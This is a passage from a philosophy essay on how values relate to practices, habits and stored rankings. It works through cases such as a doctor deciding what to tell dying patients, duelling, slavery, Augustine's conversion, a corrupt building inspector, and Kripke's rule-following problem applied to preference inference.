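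One of MacIntyre's examples might extend his argument to patients. One of four friends dies in obscure circumstances. Another finds out what happened, tells the third friend the truth and lies to the fourth. He can't then claim to have the same friendship with both. Similarly, a doctor who tells a woman that her husband is dying, and tells the husband that he is recovering, has given them very different places in his care. Oken's doctors might well have agreed, but said that the difference was kind.

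Even if every practice requires truthfulness, communities can have different rules about whom to tell the truth. MacIntyre mentions Lutheran pietists, who taught their children to tell the truth to everybody at all times, and Bantu parents, who taught theirs not to tell it to strangers for fear of witchcraft. He thinks both groups recognised truthfulness as a virtue. If so, his argument shows that doctors have to care about truthfulness but doesn't settle what they should tell the dying.

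On Raz's account, breaking bad news well is a kind of excellence that exists because a certain form of medicine developed. He also thinks being a doctor can help give meaning to a life, whereas merely not being a murderer can't. But a doctor is honest with her patient partly because the patient matters, and on Raz's view the patient would matter even if medicine didn't exist. Two good doctors may disagree about what honesty requires, one giving the survival figures straight away and the other waiting until the patient asks. Where a practice leaves such a question open, Raz thinks both can be right, just as two pianists can give very different and equally good performances of a Schubert sonata.

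Neither account shows that the doctor's valuing honesty consists in her conduct. A defender of stored values can agree that medicine created the good of a well-handled consultation, and say that the doctor now has a stored value that ranks such consultations highly. But an appeal to practices can explain how people fall short of their own values, which a theory based only on regular behaviour could not. A doctor who has been evasive all week has failed by the standards of medicine as she practises it, even if evasion is becoming her habit.

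### When the whole practice is bad

Some practices have terrible standards. For centuries, European gentlemen fought duels over insults, and duelling fits most of MacIntyre's definition of a practice. It was a cooperative activity with elaborate rules, and seconds tried to negotiate a settlement. It required courage and a kind of fairness, and it offered a form of honour that nobody could get in any other way. One could argue that it never extended human powers as painting did, but it was wrong because it killed people for very little.

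MacIntyre allows elsewhere in *After Virtue* that some practices may be evil, although he doubts that torture meets his definition of a practice. Bad practices are a weaker objection to a theory of held values than they may appear, because people do value bad things, and a theory on which no duellist really cared about honour would be false. It is harder to explain how people correct themselves. An Irish code of 1777 forbade duellists to fire in the air. A man who deliberately missed his opponent failed by that standard, though most people today would say he was right to miss. If duelling supplied the only standards he could meet or fail, it would be hard to say what he got right.

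Practices provide only some of the standards in MacIntyre's theory. A person's virtues also have to make sense within her life as a whole, and within a moral tradition that has developed over generations. A duellist who is also a father and a magistrate has to ask whether a remark at dinner is worth the risk of leaving his children without him. In a passage reproduced on the website Quotewise, MacIntyre provisionally describes the good life as one spent seeking the good life. A duellist who is killed at 23 loses most of the time he could have spent seeking it. If a duellist is a Christian, his tradition also gives him reasons not to kill for the sake of his reputation.

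This reply works for someone whose commitments conflict, but not for a man whose whole life is about honour and who belongs to a tradition of warriors. MacIntyre's own history of the virtues starts with people like this, since Homer's model of human excellence is the warrior. The justice that practices require also isn't enough to condemn every bad practice, at least if it only means judging people by their merits. A plantation owner could fully credit an enslaved man as the best farmer in the county while still owning him.

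MacIntyre can criticise the warrior or the plantation owner only by a standard from outside their practices, and he eventually supplied one. In a later prologue, which *Alasdair MacIntyre, After Virtue* excerpts, he writes that practices and traditions can function as they do only because human beings have an end that comes from their nature. He adds that he sees no value in community as such. MacIntyre readily accepts that no practice constitutes human nature in this sense, but someone who wants to build all values out of practices can't give the same reply.

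Raz can answer the objection more quickly. He holds that some values can exist only if a practice sustains them, but that a practice never guarantees that what it sustains is good. The same practices that make friendship possible also make betrayal possible. To find out whether the honour duellists sought was worth anything, people have to argue about it, using all the concepts and information they have, including those the duellists lacked. They may conclude that it was an illusory value, which nothing ever had.

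So Raz need not approve of whatever a society does. But he avoids that objection by leaving all criticism of practices to ordinary moral argument, and he admits that social dependence generally makes no difference to whether a claim about value is sound. The argument against duelling would mostly be about the people it killed. Raz exempts the value of people from social dependence, so he too relies on a standard that no practice constitutes.

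The philosopher Rahel Jaeggi tries harder to find the standard within practices. In *Critique of Forms of Life* she describes forms of life, such as the family, as bundles of social practices aimed at solving problems. According to LSE's *Book Review* (2019), she thinks a form of life succeeds or fails by its ability to learn from crises and transform them. Critics can object that people don't live up to their ideals, and also show that the ideals themselves cause trouble and need to change.

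Duelling does badly on this test. Suppose its purpose was to let gentlemen settle quarrels without starting feuds. If a liar kills the man he lied about, the duel does little to settle their quarrel, and the dead man's brothers may well seek revenge. Once people could sue for libel, duellists could see for themselves that this was a better solution.

Slavery is a harder case, because people within the same society disagreed about what the problem was. Planters wanted cheap labour, which slavery supplied profitably for generations, while for the people they enslaved the problem was slavery itself. *Kritik von Lebensformen*, a review of the German edition of Jaeggi's book, points out that in her theory people's definitions of their problems depend on the form of life they already have, and asks how they could ever come to change that form of life. *Oppressive Forms of Life* (2024) raises the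 related difficulty that some practices systematically prevent subordinated groups from helping to interpret what the practices are for. Several American states, for example, made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read. Such a society can last a long time without admitting that it has anything to learn.

Jaeggi can reply that the fault in the planters' society was that it silenced the people who knew most about its failures. This made it bad at learning, so it fails by her standard. That is a good reason to distrust the planters' confidence in their way of life, but the failure to learn was not the main fault. If planters had listened carefully to the people they enslaved and used what they heard to prevent revolts, they would have learned a lot, and slavery would have been just as wrong.

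Jaeggi can explain why the planters hadn't learned the right thing only if she counts the suffering of the enslaved as a problem for the whole form of life, even if the planters don't regard it as one. Ebner-Landy, in *Norm Smuggling*, reports Jaeggi's view that a successful form of life finds "the appropriate solution" to its problem. But a solution can suit the planters and be monstrous for everybody else, so "appropriate" needs a standard that problem-solving doesn't supply. Jaeggi relies less on outside standards than MacIntyre does, but she still has to assume that everyone's problems count.

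A practice-based theorist might hope to avoid any such standard by pointing out that everyone takes part in more than one practice. In the early 1740s John Woolman, a young Quaker in New Jersey, wrote out a bill of sale for an enslaved woman because his employer told him to. He felt so uneasy that he said so in front of his employer and the buyer. He later refused to write such documents and spent much of his life persuading other Quakers to free the people they held. Quaker worship had taught him to take this sort of unease seriously, and he used that lesson to judge the slave trade.

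This convincingly explains how someone in a slaveholding society could come to reject slavery. It doesn't explain why Woolman was right and the planters, who could appeal to their own practices, were wrong. Explaining that requires that the woman he helped to sell mattered, whatever anyone's practices were.

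## How values change through valuing

John Woolman began to turn against slavery when he found that he couldn't do a routine task for his employer with his usual ease. The American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952) thought that values generally change this way. People act from habit until something goes wrong, and then they have to work out what they want. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he treated people's values as products of valuing, the activity of caring for things and judging them.

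### From habit to an end-in-view

Dewey's theory of action begins with activity, whereas many others begin with a desire for something a person lacks. A hungry newborn cries without any aim, and someone feeds her. Eventually she gets the idea that crying brings food and cries in order to be fed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, this is the first time she acts on a desire in Dewey's sense. Her aim comes from what she was already doing and how other people responded to it, so parents who respond selectively influence what she comes to want.

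Dewey called such an aim an end-in-view, an outcome a person keeps in mind to guide what they do now. Adults don't need one for most of what they do, because habit lets them do familiar things without paying attention. But habits can outlast the reasons for them, and they fail when circumstances change. Dewey thought people need to reflect when this happens.

Dewey also distinguished prizing a thing from appraising it. A child who shouts "goody!" at an ice-cream cone prizes it. If she says "I like ice cream", she reports that she prizes it but still hasn't judged whether it is worth wanting. A woman who gets a stomach ache whenever she eats ice cream has a reason to make that judgment. She imagines what it would be like to give it up, take a pill first or buy the lactose-free kind. If she decides on the lactose-free kind, that becomes her new end-in-view. The Encyclopedia sums up her judgment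 as "try it, you'll like it". She tests it by eating some, and has to reconsider if it tastes of chalk.

*Value and Valuation* notes that Dewey attacked the distinction between means and ends. He illustrated this with Charles Lamb's story about people who discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and who then burn down more houses whenever they want pork. Dewey thought they were wrong to value the pork without considering what they had to do to get it. Someone who considers this may give up the end, rather than just look for a less destructive way to reach it.

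A decision theorist can describe both cases without supposing that anyone's values changed. The woman always liked sweet things and disliked pain, and she has only learned what causes the pain. Lamb's villagers presumably always preferred having both pork and a house to having pork alone. Dewey's account can explain how values change only if experience alters what people care about as well as their beliefs about how to get it.

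### A patient who doesn't want to know

The honest doctor habitually tells patients their results plainly and then stays to answer questions. A man waiting for a biopsy result tells her that if it's cancer, he doesn't want to know, and that she should just do whatever is necessary. The biopsy shows cancer. Telling him would override his request, but saying nothing feels to her like hiding something from him.

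She first has to find out what the problem is. He might be afraid of the word itself, of hearing how many months he has left, or of having to tell his family. When she asks, he says that his brother gave up on the day the doctors told him. She then imagines where each course of action would lead. Telling him the diagnosis anyway might destroy his trust in her. Telling him he has an infection would be easy, but he might make plans based on that. She settles on an end-in-view in which he gets his treatment without hearing the diagnosis and nobody tells him anything false. She explains what the treatment involves and what it may do to him, gets his permission to talk to his daughter, and asks the nurses not to discuss the diagnosis.

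For two weeks the plan seems to work. He sleeps better and comes to every session. Then he asks a nurse whether the infection is clearing up. She follows her instructions and says only that he's coping well with the treatment, and he goes home and tells his friends that he'll be back at work by spring. Nobody has lied to him, so the plan has met its own standard. But when the doctor hears this, she is as uneasy as if she had lied to him.

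She first changes the means, by asking the nurses to refer any question about his illness to her. Her end also changes, from avoiding false statements to having him understand that there is something he has chosen not to hear. At the next visit she tells him that it isn't an infection, that she knows more than she has told him, and that she'll answer whenever he asks. A month later he asks whether he will live to see his daughter's wedding in the autumn, and she says that he probably won't. With later patients, she forms a new habit of asking before the test how much they would want to know, which she will keep until a patient shows her what is wrong with it.

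It is harder to describe this as merely learning facts. The doctor did learn that the nurse's answer had misled him, but she already knew that silence can mislead people. She hadn't expected it to bother her so much. Perhaps she had always cared about this without noticing, or perhaps her concern became definite only when she had to act on it. Dewey's account favours the second description, but the case doesn't rule out the first. Either way, if asked beforehand what honesty required, she would have given an answer that she later rejected.

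Dewey thought that we can judge how much people value an end better by the care they take over the means to it than by what they say about it. The doctor could have kept to her first plan and called it honest. Instead, she reorganised the nurses' work and began a conversation she had been avoiding, which is good evidence that she cared about more than not lying.

### Values as ready-made things

If Dewey is right, a list of the doctor's values would have been little help to her that morning. Boenink and Kudina (2020), in *Values in responsible research and innovation*, make a similar complaint about a movement that tries to bring society's values into the design of new technology. One of its two main approaches takes values such as safety, privacy and gender equality from European political documents. The other brings together people with a stake in the technology, and some researchers who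 follow it assume that these people can simply state their values. Boenink and Kudina think both approaches risk an "entity trap", treating values as ready-made things that only need collecting. They partly blame language, because nouns like "honesty" and "autonomy" look like names for things but are shorthand for the results of a lot of valuing.

Boenink and Kudina describe values as lived, interactive and dynamic. Values are lived because people mostly value things in the course of acting, and an abstract value guides them only once somebody has worked out what it means in a particular situation. A doctor committed to respecting patients' autonomy may still have to decide what that requires with Mr Smith, who has come in with a minor complaint three weeks running. Values are interactive because people develop them in response to their surroundings, and change those surroundings by acting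 on them. Boenink and Kudina therefore suggest asking what problem a rule responded to. For example, one could ask which patients, families and doctors the Dutch rules on euthanasia suit best, and which cases still make people uneasy. Values are dynamic because a word like "privacy" can stay in use for generations while its meaning changes.

The practical benefit is clearest when values conflict. People who think of values as fixed things usually resolve a conflict by putting one value first or giving up a little of each. Boenink and Kudina point out that people can also reinterpret the values. The doctor did this when she formed a different idea of what honesty with her patient required, rather than giving up some honesty for the sake of his wishes.

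Their point about nouns is weak, because "fluency" is also a noun and nobody looks for fluency inside a French speaker. Practices can mislead an observer as easily as lists can. One of their examples is a commuter who drives to work every day and never consciously decides that comfort matters more than sustainability. They infer this ranking from her routine, but add that the routine may have started because public transport was poor. If so, it shows very little about how she ranks the two. They accept that researchers have no direct access to the values in a practice and must interpret what they observe. This makes their method slow and gives experts a larger role than asking people would.

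Boenink and Kudina discuss only how people identify values, not how to justify them, and they leave open whether their approach leads to relativism. The entity trap is therefore less of a threat to the stored-function view than it sounds, because the best way to find out what people value doesn't settle what their values consist in.

### Evidence from new technology

Kudina and Verbeek (2019), in *Ethics from Within*, studied online discussions of Google Glass to see how people gave privacy new meanings. Google Glass was a pair of smart glasses with a camera and a small display, which Google began selling to selected users in 2013. Kudina and Verbeek were interested in David Collingridge's dilemma that people can easily change a new technology before they know its effects, but find it hard to change once they know them. They add that the technology may change the values by which people judge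 it.

Suppose a man has never minded strangers seeing him in a café, but objects when one of them wears a camera. His idea of privacy may have changed from closed doors to control over recordings. Or he may always have cared about who could watch him later, but never had a reason to say so. It is hard to tell which is true from online discussions, because they don't show what the participants cared about before they heard of the device. The discussions are better evidence that people work out what privacy requires by arguing about particular cases.

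Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, studied 12 people, recruited through academic contacts, who used large language models as research assistants. Two weeks before a workshop, each participant received a diary form for recording when a model's response didn't fit the situation. Each participant then attended one of four workshops, three of them online, where they discussed what had bothered them and why it mattered. The workshops lasted about three hours each. The researchers gave participants a definition of values but no list to choose from, and looked for recurring themes in the diaries and in what participants wrote and designed.

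Arzberger and colleagues report that values "rarely surfaced explicitly" and instead became visible when something broke down or felt wrong. One participant asked for publications on movements against slavery and received mostly American material. Another asked how to handle distress among the people in a study, and the model replied that the study didn't properly reflect lived experience unless it involved people in the middle of a mental health crisis. From complaints like these, the participants arrived at values such as scientific integrity, human care and sustainability. One group also noticed that reliability and sustainability could conflict.

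Dewey would have expected this, but the study was unlikely to find anything else, because the diaries covered only responses that had gone wrong. People who were happy with a model's answers might have named the same values if asked. Participants also had trouble connecting a bad response to a value, so the workshop may have influenced which values they named. A breakdown can also reveal a value without creating it. The participant who objected to involving people in crisis presumably cared about them already, which would explain why the advice was so jarring. The study therefore supports Dewey's view of when people notice their values more than his view of where values come from.

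### A convert and a building inspector

Dewey's cycle describes how people improve their values, but people can also lose them. A religious convert and a corrupt official have both changed what they care about, but most people would describe the changes very differently.

Augustine of Hippo came to Milan in 384 as a professor of rhetoric, hoping for money and high office. He went to hear Ambrose, the bishop, to judge his speaking, and took little interest in what Ambrose said. One day, while worrying about a speech in praise of the emperor that he later admitted was full of lies, he passed a cheerful drunken beggar and envied him. In 386 he converted to Christianity and resigned his post, and he later wrote that lying is always wrong.

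An imaginary official inspects buildings for a city. In his first year he refuses a bottle of wine from a builder. The next year he accepts one, because the building is sound and he would have approved it anyway. Then he moves a friendly builder's application to the top of the pile, and later he accepts a holiday. None of these steps seems large to him, but after ten years he is signing certificates for buildings he has never visited.

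Both men think they understand life better than they used to. Augustine believed he had been blind, and the inspector believes he was naive. So we can't tell from what they say about their past which of them has learned something.

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argued in the 1970s that describing what matters to us partly shapes it. A man who can't resist rich desserts might think he is trading his health for cake. He might also think he is letting his appetites run his life, and once he sees it this way, his self-respect is at stake as well as his health. Taylor thought some descriptions are better than others, because people are trying to express something they already sense in a confused way, and they can get it wrong.

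This fits Augustine, who felt uneasy when he saw the beggar well before he learned to describe his career as a form of slavery. But the inspector has also found a new description. He calls the holidays thank-yous, which makes them easier to accept. Taylor could say that this is a distortion because it helps the inspector ignore his own discomfort. That is a good answer for the first few years, but later the inspector may no longer feel any discomfort that conflicts with the description.

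Some evidence suggests that this happens. In 2016 Neil Garrett and colleagues reported an experiment in which people advised a partner about how much money was in a glass jar. When misleading the partner benefited them, their lies grew over repeated trials, while the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion, responded less to the lying. The lies were about small sums in a laboratory, so the experiment offers only modest support for a claim about ten years of corruption.

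Talbot Brewer's *The Retrieval of Ethics* (2009) focuses more on activities than on descriptions. It discusses what Brewer calls dialectical activities, such as a good conversation, whose point people grasp only roughly at first and understand better by taking part. These resemble MacIntyre's practices, though two friends can have such a conversation without belonging to any established practice. When the friends correct what they said earlier, they are still trying to do the same thing, so they are revising what they said rather than changing the subject.

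Augustine went to Ambrose's sermons for the style and gradually found that he was following the argument. The inspector understood the point of a free holiday immediately, but he lost his grasp of the point of inspecting buildings because he stopped doing it. Corruption can also be a subtle activity, though. After ten years the inspector may know exactly whom to oblige and when to forgive a debt, and he may take a pleasure in being needed that he never suspected when he took the wine. Brewer could say that dialectical activities give people a better understanding of something that is really good, but he would then have to show that trading favours isn't really good before he could call the inspector's change a loss.

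Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about how a person can rationally try to acquire a new value. If her present values already support it, it doesn't seem to be new, and if they don't, she seems to have no reason to acquire it. Callard answers that an aspirant acts for reasons she knows are inadequate. A student who doesn't yet enjoy classical music might take a course in it and promise herself chocolate for staying awake through a symphony. She treats the chocolate as a substitute for a better reason, which she hopes to appreciate later. Augustine was in a similar position when he prayed for chastity, "but not yet", because he could see that he ought to want it more than he did.

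The inspector wasn't trying to become corrupt when he accepted a bottle of wine, so Callard's account distinguishes the two men better than Taylor's or Brewer's. But the changes people work towards aren't always good. A gentle clerk who admires his ruthless boss might train himself to stop caring about the people he dismisses. He is acting much like an aspirant, but he is destroying one of his own values. The doctor, by contrast, revised her idea of honesty without setting out to acquire a new value.

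Kaszynska (2023), in *Valuation through Narrative Intelligibility*, argues that people can make sense of valuing only as part of a story. She aims to bring together researchers who describe how valuing happens in particular places and philosophers who ask how it ought to happen. In her sense, a story needs events that unfold towards a purpose, in circumstances that limit what people can do, but the purpose can change along the way. She borrows an example from Donna Haraway, the game of making string figures, in which each new figure has its own aim but the game as a whole has none.

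This would not be a very good test for telling revision from loss, and Kaszynska doesn't offer it as one. The inspector's story makes sense because he wants nice things for his family and compromises a little more each year to get them. The apostle Paul's change is harder to present as a continuation, because he persecuted Christians until he suddenly became one. Augustine's conversion does read like a continuous story, but he wrote about it more than ten years later, when he knew the outcome and could choose the events that led to it.

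A further requirement in Kaszynska's account is more useful here. Following Dewey, she holds that valuing includes showing that others could accept the reasons for a proposed course of action. The inspector can't give his reasons to the people who live in the buildings, so he keeps his holidays secret. If his colleagues take holidays too, he could probably give them his reasons, but then the whole practice is bad.

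### Reasons that come from the value itself

Whether someone has revised a value or lost it doesn't depend on whether the change was for the better. Augustine, for example, lost his ambition and was glad to. If Christianity is true, he was right to be glad, but he still lost his ambition rather than revising it.

A person revises a value when that value gives her a reason for the change. The doctor changed her plan because her patient had come to believe something false, which anyone who cares about honesty would recognise as a reason. The inspector signed the last certificates because of money and friendship. Honesty gave him no reason to sign them, so he has lost that value, or at least betrayed it, even if all the buildings are safe.

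The inspector's first bottle of wine is a less clear case. He told himself that the building was sound, so his certificate would be true. That is the right kind of reason, and perhaps he really had decided that honest inspection is about issuing true certificates rather than refusing gifts. But anyone who decides this has to keep making sure his certificates are true, and the inspector later signed for a building he hadn't visited, ignoring the reason he had used to excuse the wine. One can't always tell from a single step whether someone is revising a value or beginning to lose it, because that depends partly on whether he keeps to his new reason when it becomes inconvenient.

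Dewey's emphasis on consequences is useful here if it covers the consequences for other people. If the inspector asks only whether he likes the results of taking favours, he will judge the experiment a success every time. Dewey wanted people to consider the widest consequences for everyone, which here include what happens to tenants when a roof collapses. If the inspector avoids thinking about the tenants, he probably still cares about them a little, and his new habits depend on his not thinking about them. The doctor's new habit doesn't have this weakness, because she formed it by finding out what her old one had done to a patient.

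### A stored ranking that learns

A defender of the stored-function view can accept all of this and treat the doctor like the child who came to love chess, whose experience left her with a new ranking. A learning rule describes the step from the old ranking to the new one:

new ranking = rule(old ranking, experience)

At first, she ranks a misleading silence as acceptable. Her unease about the nurse's answer then lowers its rank, so she asks the next patient beforehand how much he wants to know. The rule can also accommodate Taylor's account, because describing a situation differently is one of the experiences that can change a ranking, and Callard's, because an aspirant deliberately seeks out experiences that will change hers.

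This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that stored values can't change. It also explains why the doctor's lesson stayed with her, while a description of her conduct shows only that it did. But the same rule would also explain how the inspector comes to accept larger gifts. If unease moves an option down the list, he will learn to accept them as his unease fades, much as semantic drift led the simulated robot away from the light while its signal stayed high. The rule explains how values change, but it doesn't distinguish revising a value from losing it.

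The defender could say that a deeper ranking stays fixed and determines which changes count as learning. Augustine thought that everybody wants to be happy. But wanting to be happy doesn't settle whether a career at court is better than a life of prayer until the person has some idea of what happiness consists in, and that idea is what changed when Augustine converted. In 384 he was an ambitious professor, and it would be hard to find in him a deeper ranking that already settled the choice.

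Alternatively, the defender could count the learning rule among the doctor's values. Part of her caring about honesty would then be her willingness to change her mind about what it requires when a patient has been misled. This is plausible, but it concedes that her values are more than a ranking of options. It also brings the view close to the practice-based one, which already counts how people correct themselves as part of valuing.

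The two sides would still disagree about the role of the nurse and the patient. If neither had told the doctor what the patient believed, she would have kept to her first plan and thought it honest. A defender of stored values treats what they said as information that her learning rule used. A practice-based theorist thinks their exchanges with her are part of her honesty. If she moved to a hospital where nobody tells doctors what their patients have misunderstood, and her honesty gradually weakened, that wouldn't settle the matter, because a learning rule that included forgetting could also explain it. To predict anything about her, the defender would have to specify the rule, and the practice-based theorist would have to specify which exchanges her honesty depends on and how long it could last without them.

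## Why a finite practice seems to leave values undetermined

A man waiting for his biopsy result told his doctor that he didn't want to know it. She had never had to decide whether an honest doctor can keep a diagnosis from a patient at his own request. Perhaps her honesty already settled the question, and she only had to work out the answer. Or perhaps nothing about her settled it until she made up her mind. Which of these is true affects whether she revised her value or acquired a new one, since a person revises a value only if the value she already has gives her a reason for the change.

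An agent's values are determinate if there is a fact about which values she has, including what they require in cases she hasn't met. Critics of the practice-based view can argue that it makes values indeterminate:

1. On the practice-based view, only facts about an agent's practice settle what she values.
2. At any time, her practice so far consists of a finite number of actions, feelings, corrections and exchanges with other people.
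3. Any finite practice fits many different values, which agree about every case she has met and disagree about some that she hasn't.
4. So the facts about her practice don't settle which of these values she has.
5. So nothing settles it.

The first premise just states the view, and the second is true of anyone who has lived for a finite time. The third needs an argument, and the best-known one is about arithmetic.

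### Addition and quaddition

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked how a rule can determine what someone should do next, when one can make anything she does fit some rule. Saul Kripke gave the problem its most famous form in 1982, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out his example. A woman has done many sums, but never with a number as large as 57. (Everyone has some such limit, because there are infinitely many numbers.) Somebody now asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different operation, quaddition:

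x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

If the sceptic is right, and she wants to go on using "plus" as she always has, she should answer 5. Her earlier answers can't prove him wrong, since they were all correct for quaddition as well as for addition.

Kripke calls this suggestion "absolutely wild", but it isn't logically impossible. So if it is false, something about her must make it false. The obvious candidate is that she was already disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked. Kripke raises three problems for this answer. The first is that some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she isn't disposed to give any answer to sums that contain them. The sceptic can then redefine quaddition so that it differs from addition only for those numbers.

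People are also disposed to make mistakes. A man who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28. If his dispositions determine what he means by "plus", then 28 is the right answer to the question as he understands it, and he can never get a sum wrong. Kripke's third objection is that a disposition concerns what someone will say, whereas the meaning of "plus" bears on what they should say.

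Kripke considers and rejects several other candidates, including mental images and a special feeling of meaning addition. He doesn't endorse the conclusion that nobody ever means anything, which he calls "insane and intolerable". The philosopher Paul Boghossian draws a milder lesson. He thinks Kripke's argument is best understood as showing that facts about what people mean can't be reduced to natural facts, such as facts about behaviour or the brain. That would still be a problem for anyone who hopes to build values out of conduct alone, and equally for anyone who hopes to build them out of neurons.

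### The doctor's 64 rules

The problem arises for desires as well as words. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a man who wants a particular brand of cigar gets what he wants only by smoking that brand. His desire therefore divides possible outcomes into those that satisfy it and those that don't. A sceptic can ask what makes it divide them in one way rather than another, and can ask the same about the doctor's honesty.

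Suppose that only four things about a case could make a difference to whether she should tell a patient his diagnosis:

- whether the illness is fatal
- whether the patient has asked not to know
- whether his family has asked her to keep quiet
- whether he has to make a decision that depends on the diagnosis

Each has two possible answers, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 kinds of case. A complete rule specifies, for each kind, whether she should disclose the diagnosis. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 such rules.

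Suppose that, some years after the biopsy, her practice has settled ten of the 16 kinds. She tells the patient his diagnosis in the eight kinds where he hasn't asked her to keep quiet. In the other two, he has asked, his family has requested nothing and no decision depends on the diagnosis, so she keeps quiet whether or not the illness is fatal. Six kinds remain open, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit everything she has done.

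One of these rules is to respect the patient's wish in every case. Another is to respect it unless he has a decision to make. A third, which nobody would propose, is to respect it unless his family also wants her to keep quiet. Then a man who has asked not to know mentions that he is about to put his savings into a new business. Of the 64 rules, 32 require her to tell him and the other 32 require her not to. Whatever she decides, 32 rules will still fit, and her decision won't narrow down what she should do in the other five open kinds of case.

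Even if she eventually settles all 16 kinds of case, the sceptic can add any feature that all her cases have shared, such as having occurred before 2030. There are then 32 kinds of case, and she has settled only the 16 that occur before 2030, so 65,536 rules still fit. One of these rules is to be honest until the end of 2029 and to deceive everyone after that. Kripke uses the same method with the number 57.

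A real practice contains more than verdicts. The doctor explains her reasons to junior colleagues, and they challenge her when she seems inconsistent. If she has often said that patients need the truth to plan their lives, this counts against the rules that ignore the man's business. But she has also given only a finite number of explanations, and they help only if something settles what they mean. The sceptic can ask whether by "plan their lives" she meant planning before 2030.

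### No fact, or a fact that nobody knows

The objection is that a finite practice doesn't settle what someone values, not just that their values are hard to discover. A sealed will settles who inherits a house even if nobody has read it, and the doctor's practice might settle what she values even if nobody can tell what it is. Kripke rules out this kind of undiscovered fact by letting the sceptic grant the woman perfect memory and access to every fact about her mind and behaviour. If she still can't find anything that makes it true that she meant addition, he argues, no such fact exists.

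This problem is also different from vagueness, because it comes from having too many exact rules and nothing to choose between them. Quaddition gives an exact answer to every sum, and each of the 64 rules gives the doctor a clear instruction in every case. If it was unclear at some stage of Barak's depression whether he still valued his partnership, that was because valuing has no sharp threshold.

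The businessman's case could also be a conflict between values. If honesty requires the doctor to tell him and respect for his wishes requires her not to, she may not know what to do even though both values are determinate. She would probably feel that she had failed him in some way whichever she chose. But this description assumes that honesty requires her to tell him, and according to the objection, nothing in her practice settles whether it does.

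An account of values can allow some indeterminacy. Raz accepts that practices leave questions open, and Dewey would expect the doctor to work out what honesty requires only when a patient forces her to. Either could accept that, until she decides, there is no fact about whether her honesty requires her to warn the businessman. It is much harder to accept that there is no fact about whether she is committed to deceiving her patients from 2030. A good reply to the objection can leave the choice between some sensible rules open, but it has to exclude the rule that requires deception from 2030.

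### Whether a stored rule would settle it

Storage seems to help because a stored item exists before the case arises. If the doctor has a rule in her head, the rule presumably already covers the businessman, even though she has never met anyone like him.

Kripke considers the idea that a rule is "engraved on my mind as on a slate", and his answer follows Wittgenstein. Suppose the words "tell patients the truth unless they ask you not to" were written in the doctor's brain. They would settle new cases only if they had a definite meaning, and the sceptic can ask whether "patients" means all patients or only those she sees before 2030. Each further inscription added to explain the last would raise the same question.

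The entries in a table of scores have to stand for something, even though the table isn't a sentence. The signal in Rohde and Di Paolo's robot existed before each movement and anyone could inspect it, but that didn't settle whether it stood for closeness to the light or only for light on the left.

One could object that a stored value needs no interpretation and might simply cause behaviour, as the gears of an adding machine turn the wheels that display the answer. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess 2016) describes, from a transcript, a 1984 lecture in which Kripke discussed machines. Real machines jam, wear out and run out of memory, so none of them gives the right product for every pair of numbers. Always giving the right product therefore can't be what makes a machine a multiplying machine.

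Burgess illustrates this with "nultiplication", which gives the product of two numbers if they are below some enormous limit and zero if they aren't. Faults aside, every calculator ever built has behaved just as a nultiplying machine would. If someone could enter a number above the limit and the calculator displayed zero, most people would say that it had malfunctioned. But that would be true only if it was supposed to multiply, because a nultiplying machine should display zero.

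The engineers who designed a calculator can say what it was supposed to do, but nobody designed the doctor's brain. When she lies to a patient one evening because she is exhausted, a defender of stored values says that she still valued honesty and that tiredness interfered. But she might instead have a mechanism that produces honesty when she is rested and comforting lies when she is tired, in which case nothing went wrong. Examining the mechanism would show how tiredness affects it, but not whether that effect is a fault.

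Evolution might play the engineers' role, since Millikan holds that past selection determines what a body part is for. Burgess disagrees and says that after Darwin we can say what the heart does but not what it is for. Even if Millikan is right, it isn't obvious how selection could favour one function over another when both have had exactly the same effects so far.

Stabler criticizes Kripke's argument about machines in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, defending the usual definition of physical computation and arguing that people can use it to identify which function a machine computes without assuming the answer in advance. Burgess mentions another answer, based on David Lewis's work. Some distinctions may be more natural than others, whatever people think of them, and someone who can't do every sum may still mean addition because it is the natural operation closest to what she does.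 Burgess finds this incredible. If it works, it should also help the practice-based view, because the doctor's conduct could then determine a single rule, the most natural of those that fit it.

### Opposite goals and the same behaviour

Even an ideally consistent agent's preferences don't determine the zero and unit of its utility function, which are arbitrary. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this unproblematic, since changing the zero or unit doesn't change the order of the agent's preferences.

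Multiplying every score by a negative number would reverse that order. The representation theorem excludes this, but only because it describes the doctor as choosing whatever has the highest expected utility. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an observer could learn without assuming that people choose well. In one experiment they cite, digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. People would behave the same way whether the digits biased their choices or really did affect how much they wanted the goods.

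They therefore divide an agent into a ranking, R, and a planner, p, which is whatever turns the ranking into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). If the doctor always tells her patients the truth, all three of these descriptions fit:

| Score for the truth | Score for a lie | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | She takes the option with the higher score |
| −1 | 0 | She takes the option with the lower score |
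| 0 | 0 | She tells the truth whatever the scores are |

On the second description she would prefer to lie, and she defeats her own purpose every time. The same reversal works for any agent. Let −p be the planner that treats every ranking as p would treat its opposite. Then

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R),

so reversing both the ranking and the planner leaves the behaviour exactly as it was. More generally, Armstrong and Mindermann show that any ranking whatsoever fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

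This problem is worse than quaddition in one respect. The 64 rules differ on cases the doctor hasn't met, so each new case eliminates some of them. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows what the doctor would do in every possible situation, and the three descriptions still fit.

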